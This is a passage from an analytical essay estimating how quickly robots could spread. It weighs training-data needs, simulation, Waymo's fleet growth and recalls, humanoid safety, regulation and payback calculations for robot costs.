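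A larger fleet would need no such discounts. If *N* robots each record for *h* hours a day, and a fraction *u* of the recordings is new enough to be useful, then closing a gap of *G* robot-years takes

*T* = *G* / (*N* × *h*/24 × *u*).

A fleet that starts with *N* robots and doubles every year accumulates *N*(2<sup>*T*</sup> − 1)/ln 2 robot-years in *T* years, before the same allowance for idle and repetitive hours. For Goldberg's gap of 100,000 years, the results are:

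| Fleet | Recording all day, all useful | 8 hours a day, all useful | 8 hours a day, a tenth useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 robots | 10 years | 30 years | 300 years |
| 10,000 robots, doubling every year | 3 years | 4.5 years | 8 years |
| 1 million robots | 5 weeks | 16 weeks | 3 years |

If the hours of practice required rise thirtyfold, a fleet of fixed size takes thirty times as long to collect them, but a growing fleet needs only about five more years. The data gap therefore looks much less serious once robots are spreading, and it mainly slows the start.

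All of this assumes that experience from every robot goes into a common pool. The roboticist Gill Pratt argued for such pooling in 2015, in an article that the economist Arnold Kling quotes. Robots communicate at over a billion bits a second, compared with about 10 for people, so each robot can share what it learns with all the others. A robot could also start adding to common knowledge almost as soon as it leaves the factory, instead of taking decades as a person does.

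The shirt-folding result supports Pratt's view, because skills from one kind of robot carried over to another. Commercial interests are a greater obstacle to sharing than differences between robots. Eric Jang, who led AI work at the robot company 1X, wrote in 2024 that a company selling only the software would struggle to get data, since neither robot makers nor their customers want to hand it over. Several rival fleets would then have to close the gap separately.

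Pooling data also adds little if every robot does the same thing. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, collected 22 years' worth of data in four years by sorting more than 100 million parcels. The data improved its machines and helped them learn to stack parcels, but they still only handle parcels. Goldberg nevertheless thinks the way forward is to use conventional engineering to make robots reliable enough for narrow paid jobs, and to let the data from each job help with the next.

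Deepak Pathak, who runs the robotics company Skild, describes a chicken-and-egg problem in Understanding AI's *Robot startups are trying everything*. Robots have to be useful before anyone will deploy them, but they need a lot of data to become useful. Collecting that data with robots that do no useful work would be expensive. It Can Think estimates that running 1,000 robots for a year on varied tasks would cost about a billion dollars. At that price, 100,000 robot-years would cost $100 billion.

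Recording people avoids this problem. A full-time job is about 2,000 hours a year, so about 440,000 workers wearing cameras could record 877 million hours in one year. Companies have started on a small scale. In May the start-up Shift offered to clean New York apartments for free, with cameras under the brims of the cleaners' caps, and planned to sell the recordings to robotics companies. Human-level AI could make such recording routine. Davidson and Hadshar expect a first stage in which AI directs human workers through cameras and microphones, so ordinary work would also produce training data.

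Such recordings still lack much of what a robot needs. Goldberg notes that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but that it is extremely difficult to recover exact three-dimensional finger movements from flat images. Wearable devices can measure hand movements more directly. Neither method guarantees that the data include the forces involved, the omission Brooks worries about.

### Simulation and learned world models

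Where simulation works, it is the cheapest substitute for physical practice. In sim-to-real transfer, engineers train a controller on a virtual robot and then install it on a physical one. They randomly vary the terrain, friction or weight during training so that real conditions resemble one more variation. In 2018, OpenAI used this method to train a robot hand to turn a block in its fingers.

Training in simulation works very well for walking. The humanoid maker Figure says it can generate years of simulated experience in a few hours, and that its robot could then walk in the real world. Skild trained a controller for the equivalent of 1,000 years that kept a four-legged robot moving even after engineers sawed its legs in half. Understanding AI reports that essentially every humanoid company now teaches walking in simulation.

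Using tools and handling objects is harder, partly because random attempts almost never succeed. In a 2017 experiment, researchers tried to train a simulated robot to hammer a nail. It learned nothing useful when they rewarded only the finished job. When they also rewarded steps such as touching and lifting the hammer, it learned in 50 hours, but its technique was awkward. With 25 human demonstrations, it learned in about six hours and hammered better. A small amount of human data can therefore save a lot of trial and error.

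The other difficulty is that grasping involves small deformations and changing friction that engineers can neither measure nor model well. Goldberg says that an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI tried to overcome this by generating a wide variety of training data, with 5,704 hours of simulated movements in 94,200 virtual environments. A real robot trained on this data could do tasks such as putting an apple on a plate. The researchers left out cloth, rope and food, as well as tasks such as fitting a peg into a hole, because simulators do not reproduce them accurately enough.

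These exceptions matter for the spread of robots because assembly consists largely of fitting parts together. A robot could practise reaching, carrying and walking almost entirely in simulation and still need real practice to assemble another robot. But a robot factory repeats a limited number of assembly steps, so collecting one hour of robot data per task, as with GEN-1, would be manageable there, though unpredictable repair work would require much more data.

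Learned world models might eventually cover some of what simulators miss. A world model is a network that predicts how a scene will change, using patterns learned from video instead of equations programmed by engineers. π0.7 uses one only to generate a picture of what the scene should look like a few seconds later, and the controller moves towards that picture. The pictures improved shirt folding on the unfamiliar arms. They were also essential for moving food from a microwave to a fridge, which the training data had shown only in reverse.

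Practising inside a world model is more ambitious, because every prediction has to be accurate enough for what the robot learns to work in reality. According to Inference Magazine, it is much easier to imagine models like Genie 2, an early Google DeepMind model that turned an image into a consistent virtual world for up to a minute, helping with planning and coarse movements than with fine control. A model trained on video is also limited by what video shows, since a tight screw and a loose one can look the same.

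### Would human-level AI need as much practice?

The data gap assumes current learning methods, but people learn from much less data. A 20-year-old who has been awake 16 hours a day has had about 117,000 hours of experience. GEN-1 was trained on more than four times as much, yet a 20-year-old can do far more with their hands. If human-level AI learned as efficiently as people do, the quantity of data would no longer be a serious problem, though the data would still have to cover the right things.

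A reader of Inference Magazine argues that people learn to use an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot in hours, so an AI that could not do the same would not really have matched human intelligence. The ten operators who folded shirts fit this description well, since they succeeded four times out of five with robot arms they had not used for that task before. Jang similarly argues, from the engineering side, that robots and language models pose the same underlying problems, and he expects human-level AI with and without a body to arrive at roughly the same time.

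However, the comparison overstates how quickly people learn. Those operators had hundreds of hours of practice with robots and a lifetime of handling cloth. Evolution may also have given the human brain a head start that a count of waking hours leaves out. And children push, drop and squeeze things and feel the result, which is probably worth more per hour than a recording of somebody else's hands.

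Language models became good at office work by processing far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. A system that reached human level this way might still learn slowly in new domains, in which case it would need a very large amount of physical data. Binder's AI would not have this problem, since by definition it can already steer robots, but an AI that had mastered only research, programming and office work might.

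Such an AI could try to design better learning methods. According to Inference Magazine, this would probably be slower than AI research in general, because a computer can test a new language model by itself while a robot controller needs expensive tests in the real world. The testing seems manageable for short tasks. To distinguish a controller that succeeds 99% of the time from one that succeeds 98% of the time takes roughly 2,300 attempts with each, at customary statistical standards. GEN-1 folds a box in about 12 seconds, so one robot could make 2,300 attempts in under eight hours, plus the time to reset the boxes. For a five-minute task, one robot would need eight days, and 100 robots would need about two hours. Physical testing becomes a severe limit when each attempt takes weeks or a failure destroys something valuable.

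### Know-how that nobody has written down

Some of the knowledge robots would need is specific to particular factories and machines. In his debate with Cotra, Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings a specific machine needs to avoid a specific fault. Experienced workers have this tacit knowledge but have never put it into words.

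Cotra and Lee disagree about how much this would hold AI back. Cotra replies that companies would already have trained AI on such knowledge, because automating the work would be profitable. Cotra adds that an AI with enough general intelligence could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve through experiment. Lee accepts that both abilities will probably be much greater in ten years.

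His thought experiment also assumes harsher conditions than robots would face when they first spread. Cotra and Lee were discussing whether AI could survive without people, but experts would still be at work when human-level AI arrived. The AI could watch them, ask them questions and read every machine's records. Some experts might refuse to help an AI that would replace them, though employers could pay them well for a skill they had to teach only once.

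Yet tacit knowledge slows the growth of industry even while the experts are alive. Lee suggests that the difficulty of transferring it from Taiwan may be the main obstacle to building more chip factories in the United States. An AI could ease this, since a copy that had learned the work in one factory could run in another. But it would still have to learn the quirks of newly built machines on site. If each trial took a month, a single production line would allow only twelve successive trials a year, however fast the AI could think. Running many lines in parallel would speed up learning, but someone would have to build those lines first.

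## How robots already at work have performed and spread

Driverless taxis have done this kind of on-site learning on public roads, under regulators' supervision. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs about 4,000 of them. Its history shows that a robot can take a long time to become common after it first works.

### Waymo from one car to 4,000

Google started its self-driving car project in 2009, according to Waymo's *Sharing our safety framework for fully autonomous operations* (2020). In 2015 a blind man, Steve Mahan, rode through Austin in a small car with a top speed of 25 miles an hour. Waymo (2020) counts this as the first self-driving ride on public roads. Bloomberg's *Waymo begins fully driverless rides in Arizona* (2020) reports that a few hundred customers near Phoenix began riding without a safety driver in the summer of 2019. Waymo opened the driverless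 service to the public in October 2020.

The project therefore took 11 years to launch a public driverless service. Six years later, the service still covers only some American cities. According to Bloomberg estimates reported in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026), more than half the cars are in San Francisco and Los Angeles, while San Antonio and Denver have a few dozen each.

Growth has been fast at times. Waymo's weekly paid rides rose from 50,000 in May 2024 to 500,000 in March 2026, according to Liberal.gr's *Waymo*. They doubled about every six and a half months, close to the recent pace of humanoid production. Waymo is still much smaller than Uber, which provides 500,000 passenger trips in less than half an hour.

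Since then growth has slowed. In October 2025 Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, set a target of one million rides a week by the end of 2026 (Observer, *Waymo Co-CEO Tekedra Mawakana on What’s Next*, 2025). By September 2026 Waymo was providing a little over half a million. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) analyses the more detailed data that California publishes. Rides there in September were 50% higher than a year earlier. At that rate, rides double about every 20 months.

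A shortage of cars may not be the main reason. In the third quarter, Waymo's cars drove 47.9% of their California miles without a rider, up from 41.1% in the second. Hubbard suggests the fleet may have grown faster than demand, though the company was also preparing to serve new areas.

Waymo reportedly wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027. Ramirez, in *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports*, relays these figures from unnamed sources. To meet these targets, the fleet would have to double every six months, but it grew by only about a third between December 2025 and October 2026. UA.News' *Waymo aims for 20,000 robotaxis by end of 2027* notes that the company will also need more remote operators, and more depot staff to charge and maintain the cars.

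### Why the last errors take longest

Lee recalls in Cotra and Lee that Waymo's software handled 99% of cases correctly about ten years ago. People tried to extrapolate when it would reach 99.99%, but that was very hard to predict.

Small differences in reliability matter because jobs have many steps. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, and one error spoils the job, then a job of *n* steps succeeds with probability

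*p*<sup>*n*</sup>.

Proving high reliability is also slow. To show with 95% confidence that its success rate per step is at least *p*, a robot has to complete about 3/(1 − *p*) steps in a row without an error.

| Success per step | Average steps per error | 100-step jobs without an error | Error-free steps needed as proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100 | 37% | 300 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 90% | 3,000 |
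| 99.99% | 10,000 | 99% | 30,000 |

Raising reliability from 99% to 99.99% means eliminating 99 of every 100 errors. The remaining errors are rare, so engineers need far more hours of operation to find each one, and then more hours to check that the repair worked.

A robot that notices and corrects its mistakes would finish more jobs than the table shows. Du and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra recovered from 57.7% of its mistakes. At that rate, a robot with 99% success per step would finish about 65% of 100-step jobs instead of 37%.

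Waymo's cars still had trouble with roadworks long after they could handle ordinary streets. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the American road safety regulator, NHTSA, cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones six times in April 2026. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo took its cars off the freeways and recalled the software on 3,871 vehicles.

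It began installing the corrected software on 16 June, four weeks after restricting freeway driving, and had updated every driverless car by 29 June. According to the filing, the cars first returned to freeways on 25 June, while Hubbard puts the return at the end of July, with access coming back gradually. In California, rides fell from about 315,000 a week in June to 288,000 in July and August, then rose to 357,000 in September.

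Waymo's cars have mishandled other rare situations too. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counts this recall as the company's sixth, after others for flooded roads and stopped school buses. In the incident that led to the flood recall, an empty car detected the water, slowed down and kept going, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*.

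Human-level AI would probably prevent many such errors, because a person who sees cones and workers understands that a lane is closed. It could also shorten the four weeks of diagnosis and programming, but it would do less to speed up the collection of evidence. Showing that a serious failure happens less than once in a million miles requires driving about 3 million miles without one. Waymo's Californian cars cover that distance in eight days, but ten trial cars each driving 170 miles a day would need almost five years. Simulation could replace some of those miles if regulators trusted it, but new kinds of robot would still start with small fleets and little evidence.

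### Robots that stop and ask for help

Waymo could remove the driver before eliminating every error because a car that cannot handle a situation can stop and get help from a remote worker. Its cars in California requested help 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026, or about four times per 100 rides. They made one request every 206 miles, or roughly every ten hours at an average of 20 miles an hour. The rate per mile was the same as in the second quarter, so remote work is growing at the same rate as miles driven.

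The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is independent of Waymo, found that Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, according to Ibrahim in *D.C. Rejects Robotaxis To Protect Jobs*. The cars still need help about once a working day. A human-level AI could handle most of those requests, but someone would still have to go and move a car that will not restart. San Francisco officials complain that police officers or firefighters sometimes have to do this.

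Stopping can itself be dangerous when many machines do it at once. On 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis from the Chinese company Baidu halted on the streets of Wuhan and stranded their passengers, some of them in fast traffic. Police suspected a system fault. Cars that share software and servers can all fail within the same minute, which a hundred human drivers are very unlikely to do. Robots that share everything they learn would have the same weakness, and human-level AI would not remove it unless engineers kept some of the machines independent.

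### Delivery robots, wear and repair

Starship's delivery robots are much simpler than cars. Each is a box on wheels that carries food along the pavement at four miles an hour. Lee saw them at George Mason University in Virginia six years before his debate with Cotra, and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Starship has since grown much larger, but its robots still aren't everywhere.

Lee says he does not know exactly why, but he suspects some combination of the engineering needed to make the robots more reliable and easier to repair, the labour needed to maintain them, and low profit on each delivery. He does not think the hardware needed a major breakthrough.

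We can't separate these causes using one journalist's account of one company, but low profit makes all the others worse. Suppose each delivery leaves $1 for repairs and a technician's visit costs $50. The robot has to make 50 deliveries to pay for each visit. A robot whose work was worth $30 an hour could pay for the same visit in less than two hours. Starship is therefore a good precedent for cheap services but a weaker one for skilled industrial work.

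Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, raised a similar objection, saying that the incentive to automate chip factories looks much stronger. Lee was unsure. Replacing the staff would save their wages, but he doubted that it would make the factories run much faster.

Humanoids have more parts that can wear out than simple wheeled robots do. Lee contrasts the human body, which can work for decades, with a prototype that costs perhaps a million dollars, runs for an hour or two per charge and needs repair after a few days. Battery life is a smaller problem than the need for repair, because a robot that ran for two hours and then charged for one could still work 16 hours a day.

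Breakdowns matter less when robots can be repaired on site. Suppose 1,000 robots each work 16 hours a day at human speed and break down once a week. They would do about as much as 2,000 people on eight-hour shifts and need 143 repairs a day. If each repair took a technician four hours on site, the robots would need about 72 technicians on duty each day, which is acceptable for that much work. Breakdowns would be a bigger problem if each robot had to go back to its maker, as in Lee's example of the worn elbow motor, or if replacement parts were expensive.

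Human-level AI could spot a failing motor early and talk an inexperienced person through the repair. It could also design a better joint. But the existing joints would keep wearing out in the meantime, and a new one meant to last five years needs endurance tests. Engineers can speed these up by running many joints at once under heavy loads, but they cannot be sure that such tests reproduce years of ordinary use.

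### Humanoids in factories and warehouses

Selling thousands of humanoid robots does not guarantee that they will become common. Rethink Robotics, which Brooks founded in 2008, sold thousands of its Baxter and Sawyer factory robots. Brooks calls them humanoids, though they had arms but no legs.

A trial of today's walking humanoids should answer the questions that Californian regulators ask about Waymo. A customer needs to know how many parts the robot moves per hour compared with a person, how long it runs between failures and how often someone has to step in. The length of the trial also matters. If ten robots worked 2,000 hours each and nobody was hurt, those 20,000 hours would show with 95% confidence only that injuries were rarer than one per 6,700 robot-hours. In a workplace with 1,000 robots, a rate just below that limit would still mean an injury about every seven hours.

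The way humanoid robots balance creates a risk of injury. When one starts to tip, powerful motors drive its legs to recover. If it falls anyway, its stiff metal legs are still moving fast and can hit anyone nearby. Brooks advises people to stay at least 3 metres from a full-size walking robot.

Experience with small humanoids is a misleading guide to larger ones. A robot twice as tall with the same proportions weighs 2³ = 8 times as much, and Brooks concludes that it needs eight times the energy. Its fall releases 16 times the energy, because the heavier body also drops from twice the height. A walking robot falls over if it loses power, whereas a self-driving car can usually stop where it is when its software can't handle a situation.

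Brooks does not expect humanoids to be approved to share space with people until someone invents a much safer way for them to walk. A commenter on his essay, who appears to work for the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, replies that industrial safety standards are already being extended to humanoids. Until then, a humanoid can work in a separate cell, as other industrial robots do. The commenter calls 24 months a conservative estimate of the time until a robot can safely leave its cell in a factory. Brooks is unconvinced, and says he was once far too close to one of Agility's robots when it fell.

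Enclosing a humanoid robot in a cell, away from people, solves the immediate safety problem. But it removes much of the reason to buy a humanoid, which is that it can work without changes to the workplace. Inside a cell, a humanoid also competes with a robot arm bolted to the floor, which cannot fall over and needs no battery.

Lee thinks a simpler robot is usually a better choice than a humanoid. In most jobs, he says, a cheaper and more durable robot can do 90% of the task if a person puts a box of parts next to it. If a fixed arm costs $2 an hour to run and one worker paid $20 an hour looks after ten arms, each workstation costs $4 an hour. A humanoid that needed no human help and worked as fast as the arm would have to cost less than $4 an hour, including repairs, to be cheaper. At half the speed, it would have to cost less than $2. Better AI would not necessarily make the humanoid competitive,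 since the same AI could also make the arm more capable.

Cotra agrees that specialised machines came first but expects general-purpose robots to take over the harder physical tasks, much as language models took over many kinds of office work at once. The case for general-purpose robots is strongest where the work keeps changing, because a company cannot buy a separate machine for every unexpected repair. Lee concedes that cheap, reliable humanoids could do most jobs even with poor hands if companies redesigned their equipment, for example by fitting larger knobs.

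Binder calculates that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. That assumes everyone whose job disappeared could move to the remaining tasks. If only a quarter of the workforce had the skills and lived close enough to do them, the limit would be fivefold. Even fivefold growth would put robots in most factories, even if none were humanoid. Robots would spread less in homes and on building sites, because one person there cannot easily look after ten machines at once.

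### Permission

Good safety figures have not been enough to get driverless cars into every city. In Washington, D.C., Councilmember Charles Allen introduced a bill in May 2026 to legalise commercial robotaxis. Its terms included 250,000 miles of testing, $6 million for a three-year permit, $5 million of insurance and an initial limit of 200 cars, according to Reason's *D.C. Wants To Charge Robotaxis $6 Million. Unions Still Say No* (2026). Spread over 200 cars, the permit would have cost $10,000 per car per year, on top of a tax of 15 cents a mile.

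Allen later added a limit of 800 cars across the city and collective bargaining rights for Uber and Lyft drivers. A council committee still rejected the bill in November by a 3–3 vote. Ibrahim, writing for a magazine that favours deregulation, attributes the defeat mainly to worries about jobs. Fox 5 DC's *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails* also mentions doubts about how the cars would handle motorcades and protests.

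Drivers' organisations have had similar success elsewhere. In February, New York's governor withdrew a plan to allow robotaxis outside New York City after drivers opposed it, according to Newsmax's *New York Gov. Hochul Pulls Plug on Robotaxi Expansion* (2026). State law still requires a licensed driver with a hand on the wheel. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars* that a union representing more than 70,000 drivers persuaded the Massachusetts governor's office to drop a similar provision.

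Binder accepts that regulation would slow the spread of robots but argues that it could not stop it, because some government would eventually allow them. If one state banned them, he argues, factories would go up in a neighbouring state, which would collect the profits. If the United States refused them and China did not, China would soon have a much larger industrial base.

The vehicle record supports him on one point. Refusals in New York and Washington did not stop Waymo from opening in 15 cities across eight states, or California from approving a large expansion in August. A government that wants the technology can also relent quickly, as China's has. It stopped issuing new permits after the Wuhan failure, according to The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. San Vicente (2026) reports in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*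 that permits were available again by late July. An earlier freeze, which followed protests by Wuhan residents over taxi drivers' jobs, also lasted only several months.

There is less evidence that competition forces reluctant governments to give way. A supporter of the Washington bill warned that Maryland or Virginia would legalise driverless vehicles first if the city refused. But Teamsters Local 639's *DC TEAMSTERS, LABOR COALITION DEMAND CITY COUNCIL REJECT ANTI-WORKER WAYMO BILL* (2026) lists both among seven states where bills to do so had failed that year. The union opposes such bills, but its list suggests that neither state was rushing to pass one.

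Taxis are a weak test of Binder's argument, however, because taxi rides can't be imported. A city that bans robotaxis keeps its drivers' jobs and loses little to its neighbours. A state that banned robot factories, by contrast, would have to compete with cheap imports from places that allowed them. The taxi record is probably a better guide to robots in shops, hospitals and homes, where the work also has to be done on site.

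Human-level AI could write permit applications and analyse accidents far faster than people can, which would help where officials are waiting for evidence. It would not settle the argument over jobs, because robots that can do more kinds of work threaten more workers. It could also complicate recalls and liability. Waymo owns every car in its recall, so it could repair them all without contacting customers. A company that sold humanoids to thousands of small businesses would have to contact each of them, and after an accident it might have to argue over whether the AI, the body or the customer's maintenance was at fault.

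## Cost calculations: what a robot costs and what it could earn

Companies would accept the cost of permits, recalls and remote helpers if robots earned enough, and three published calculations suggest that capable robots would. Todd estimates that a humanoid would eventually cost less than $1 an hour to run. Binder calculates in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) that a robot could pay for itself in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar, in their Forethought note, get five months from a simple version of the same calculation and about a year after corrections. All three calculations assume that the robot can already do a person's job, so they apply only after the control delay.

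| | Todd | Binder | Davidson and Hadshar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of one robot | $10,000 | $30,000 | $100,000 |
| Value of a year's work | Not estimated | About $260,000 | About $240,000 |
| Result | Hardware at $0.40 an hour | Payback in six weeks | Payback in five months, before corrections |

Binder multiplies a wage of $30 an hour by all 8,760 hours in a year. Davidson and Hadshar start from a manual worker's $40,000 a year, triple it because the robot works day and night, and double it because AI would direct the robot as well as the most productive people direct themselves. The resulting estimates of yearly earnings are within 10% of each other, so nearly all of the gap between Binder's payback time of six weeks and Davidson and Hadshar's five months comes from the price of the robot. Binder uses a plausible cost in mass production, while Davidson and Hadshar use a rough average for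 robots on sale in 2025, whose prices they put at $30,000 to $150,000. At the bottom of that range, their payback time would also be about six weeks.

### The experience curve

Todd's $10,000 is a forecast. He starts with a $100,000 robot and lets its cost fall by 20% each time production doubles, as the cost of solar power did. Engineers call this an experience curve:

*c* = *c*<sub>0</sub> (*Q*/*Q*<sub>0</sub>)<sup>−*b*</sup>.

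Here *c*<sub>0</sub> is the cost of a unit when manufacturers have made *Q*<sub>0</sub> of them, and *c* is the cost when they have made *Q*. If the cost falls 20% each time cumulative production doubles, *b* = −log₂(0.8) ≈ 0.32. Ten doublings multiply production by about 1,000 and cost by 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107, so a unit that initially cost $100,000 would cost about $10,700.

The result depends heavily on the 20%. Todd notes that other industries range from 5% to 40%.

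| Fall in cost per doubling | *b* | Cost after ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.07 | $60,000 |
| 20% | 0.32 | $10,700 |
| 40% | 0.74 | $600 |

Davidson and Hadshar collected similar estimates. For the economy as a whole, production has to double three times to halve costs, which is almost exactly Todd's rate. Their only figure for robots comes from the investment firm ARK Invest, which claims that a single doubling halves costs but does not publish its data. At that rate, a $100,000 robot would cost about $100 after ten doublings, too little to pay for the materials.

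*Q* in the formula is cumulative production, the number of robots ever made, but Todd applies the curve to yearly output. Both rise by the same factor while output grows at a steady rate, so the difference matters only when growth speeds up or stops. Suppose output had been doubling every year and then grew tenfold a year for three years. Yearly output would be 1,000 times higher, but cumulative production would be only about 560 times higher, so a robot would cost $13,100 instead of the $10,700 calculated from yearly output. If output then levelled off at 10 million a year, the cost would stop falling under Todd's version but would fall another 20% within about a year if calculated from cumulative production.

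Under the cumulative version, somebody also has to buy the expensive early robots. With *b* at 0.32, the average robot made on the way down the curve costs about one and a half times as much as the last one. This premium is modest if the robots work, but the buyers take a large loss if they don't.

### Robot prices in late 2026

Humanoid prices have fallen much faster than the cost of making them. ECNS's *Humanoid robots enter mass market* (2026) cites the prospectus of Unitree, one of the largest Chinese makers. Between 2023 and the first three quarters of 2025, Unitree's average selling price fell from 593,000 yuan to 167,000 (about $87,000 to $25,000 at the 2026 exchange rate), while its average production cost fell only from 73,200 yuan to 62,200 (about $10,800 to $9,200).

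Todd's $100,000 was close to what a customer paid in 2023, but Unitree was already building robots for about a tenth of that. He applied a curve for production costs to a sale price that was mostly margin. Unitree has since reached the production cost that he expected only after a thousandfold expansion, though with robots that cannot do the work he has in mind.

Unitree's costs have also fallen more slowly than the curve predicts. With Denain and Rivière's six-month doubling time, world output would have doubled nearly four times over the period, so the 15% saving works out to about 4% per doubling. This is rough, because Unitree changed its range of models and its own output may have grown at a different rate. Even at 4% per doubling, ten more doublings would reduce a cost of $9,200 to about $6,000.

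Prices could fall further without any improvement in manufacturing, because Unitree's gross margin across all its products was still 54% in the first nine months of 2026, according to IT之家's *宇树科技上市后首份财报公布* (2026). Sales and shipment figures in Global Times' *Falling prices, broad use scenarios fuel Chinese adoption of humanoid robots* (2026) imply that the average humanoid sold in China in 2025 cost about $16,000. Prices of current models vary widely. The prices below come from ECNS and from a November sale by the American company FFR (2026).

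| Humanoid | Price |
|---|---|
| Noetix Bumi, for consumers | About $1,500 |
| Unitree R1, basic version | About $4,000 |
| FFR Master Mini, for education and sports | From $8,990 |
| Astribot T1, for industry | From about $13,000 |
| FFR Master Classic | From $29,990 |
| Leju Kuavo, 2025 average | About $45,000 |

Binder's $30,000 is therefore an ordinary price for a larger humanoid, and $100,000 is now on the high side. Nobody sells a humanoid that can do most manual jobs, so its price is unknown, but better hands would add to the cost. According to *Tesla and Amazon are building the workforce a 1921 play imagined* (Alexander, 2026), Tesla is aiming for less than $20,000 for Optimus, which was in early production in November.

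### The cost of an hour's work

A $10,000 robot that works around the clock for three years costs $0.38 an hour. Todd adds maintenance at a third of the purchase price per year, which doubles the hourly cost, and three cents an hour for electricity. He assumes that the robot processes 3,000 tokens a minute, ten times what a person takes in or puts out as text, using OpenAI's most expensive model of early 2025. Computing then costs about $10 an hour, more than 90% of the total.

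He expects the $10 to become negligible within six years, because AI algorithms become about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, it would fall to just over a cent, assuming the AI's level of ability stays fixed. Companies may instead spend the savings on larger models that make fewer mistakes, and the cost would then fall more slowly.

Binder instead estimates how much computing a robot needs from the human brain. He assumes that 10¹⁵ operations a second are enough to match a brain, with a plausible range spanning four orders of magnitude. An eight-chip server performs 30 times as many, so it could run 30 robots. At the price in his appendix, $2.50 an hour per chip, renting the server would cost 67 cents per robot-hour. Buying the server and its share of a data centre would cost about $14,000 per robot, almost half as much as the robot's body, and would lengthen the payback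 time from six weeks to nine. If robots needed ten times as much computing, the computing would cost more than the bodies.

Maintenance costs are just as uncertain. *CostNav* (2025), a benchmark for the economics of delivery robots, cites a source that puts yearly upkeep at 10–20% of the purchase price for standard service robots, and more for humanoids that need a specialist technician. Todd's estimate of a third is higher, but a commenter used the example of a car to argue that it was still far too low. The average American drives 45,000 miles in three years, while a car driven 20 hours a day would cover about a million miles in that time and need about 22 times the normal upkeep. If normal upkeep is 10% of the car's price each year, the heavily used car would need 220%. Todd conceded that his hardware costs could be off by a factor of two.

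The comparison probably overstates the problem, because some repairs depend on a machine's age and not on its use. Even if annual maintenance cost 220% of the purchase price, it would come to $2.50 an hour for a $10,000 robot. For a $100,000 robot it would be $25 an hour, which is most of a $30 wage.

Unitree seems to have prioritized low cost. In Understanding AI's *I spent $4,000 on a robot dog from China*, Lee reports that one expert thinks the company's motors wear out sooner than some rivals', while an engineer who took apart one of its robot dogs guesses that replacing a leg takes less than a minute. Lee's robot dog walked two miles to his office with battery to spare. On the way home, uphill and in 30°C heat, it collapsed near his door with its battery nearly empty and an internal temperature of 84°C. One trip by a cheap robot on a hot day is weak evidence about factory machines, but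 heat, as well as charging, could keep a robot from working all 8,760 hours in a year.

These costs fit into one formula. Let *K* be the price of the robot, *H* the hours it works in a year, *s* its speed as a fraction of a person's, *w* the hourly wage, *e* the hourly cost of computing and electricity, and *M* yearly maintenance. The payback time in years is

*T* = *K* / [*H*(*sw* − *e*) − *M*].

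The table starts with Binder's case and makes it less favourable one step at a time. Each row keeps the changes above it.

| Assumption | Payback time |
|---|---|
| $30,000 robot, $30 an hour, 8,760 hours a year | 6 weeks |
| 16 hours of work a day | 9 weeks |
| Half of human speed | 4 months |
| Maintenance at a third of the price per year | 5 months |
| Computing at $10 an hour | 19 months |
| $100,000 robot | Never |

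None of these assumptions is extreme, but together they turn an excellent investment into a loss. Computing contributes most to the loss, because at half speed the robot produces only $15 an hour and running the AI costs $10 of that. If computing cost 67 cents an hour, even the $100,000 robot would pay for itself in two years.

The formula also leaves out the losses caused when a robot stops working. A robotics executive told IEEE Spectrum that a halted production line can cost tens of thousands of dollars a minute. At $10,000 a minute, one minute of downtime equals two weeks of the robot's earnings in Binder's best case. Many industrial customers therefore want machines that work 99.99% of the time. A robot that moves boxes to a storage area, where a short delay costs little, could be much less reliable and still pay for itself.

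### From payback time to doubling time

Even if a robot earns its own cost in five months, the number of robots would take longer than that to double, as Davidson and Hadshar explain. The price of a robot includes only a small charge for the factory that made it, because the owner spreads the cost of the building and machines over many years of output. For the stock of robots to double in a year, new factories have to be built within that year, and the robots' earnings have to cover the full cost of those factories at once. If factories are normally written off over ten years, the factory part of the price rises tenfold.

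They judge a doubling time of two years to be feasible, since factory costs would then rise only fivefold while the robots would produce six times as much as in five months. Two years is in fact 4.8 times five months, but their conclusion survives because factories account for only part of a robot's price. If that part is a fraction *φ* of $100,000, a doubling time of *T* years has to satisfy

240,000 *T* = 100,000 (1 − *φ* + 10*φ*/*T*).

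The left side is what a robot earns in *T* years, and the right side is the cost of a new robot and its share of a new factory. *T* is about 10 months if *φ* is 10%, and 15 months if *φ* is 30%. If factories were the whole cost, *T* would be two years.

A factory normally takes one to two years to build, and Davidson and Hadshar expect that building one in weeks would add very large costs. With both corrections, their estimate is one to two years. They then reduce it to about a year or less by assuming that half the cost of a robot is pay for human thinking that AI could do almost for free. They give no evidence for that share. Unitree spent 14% of its revenue on research and development in the first nine months of 2026, though pay for engineers and managers at its suppliers would add to the share that goes to human thinking.

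A robot's payback time also differs from the economy's doubling time because a robot's wages can buy another robot only if the economy has the factories, metal and power to make one. In Binder's model, if robots and computing cost ten times as much, the payback time would rise to more than a year, but the whole economy's doubling time would rise only from 1.2 to 2.1 years, because most of what has to double is other equipment.

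### What happens to earnings as robots multiply

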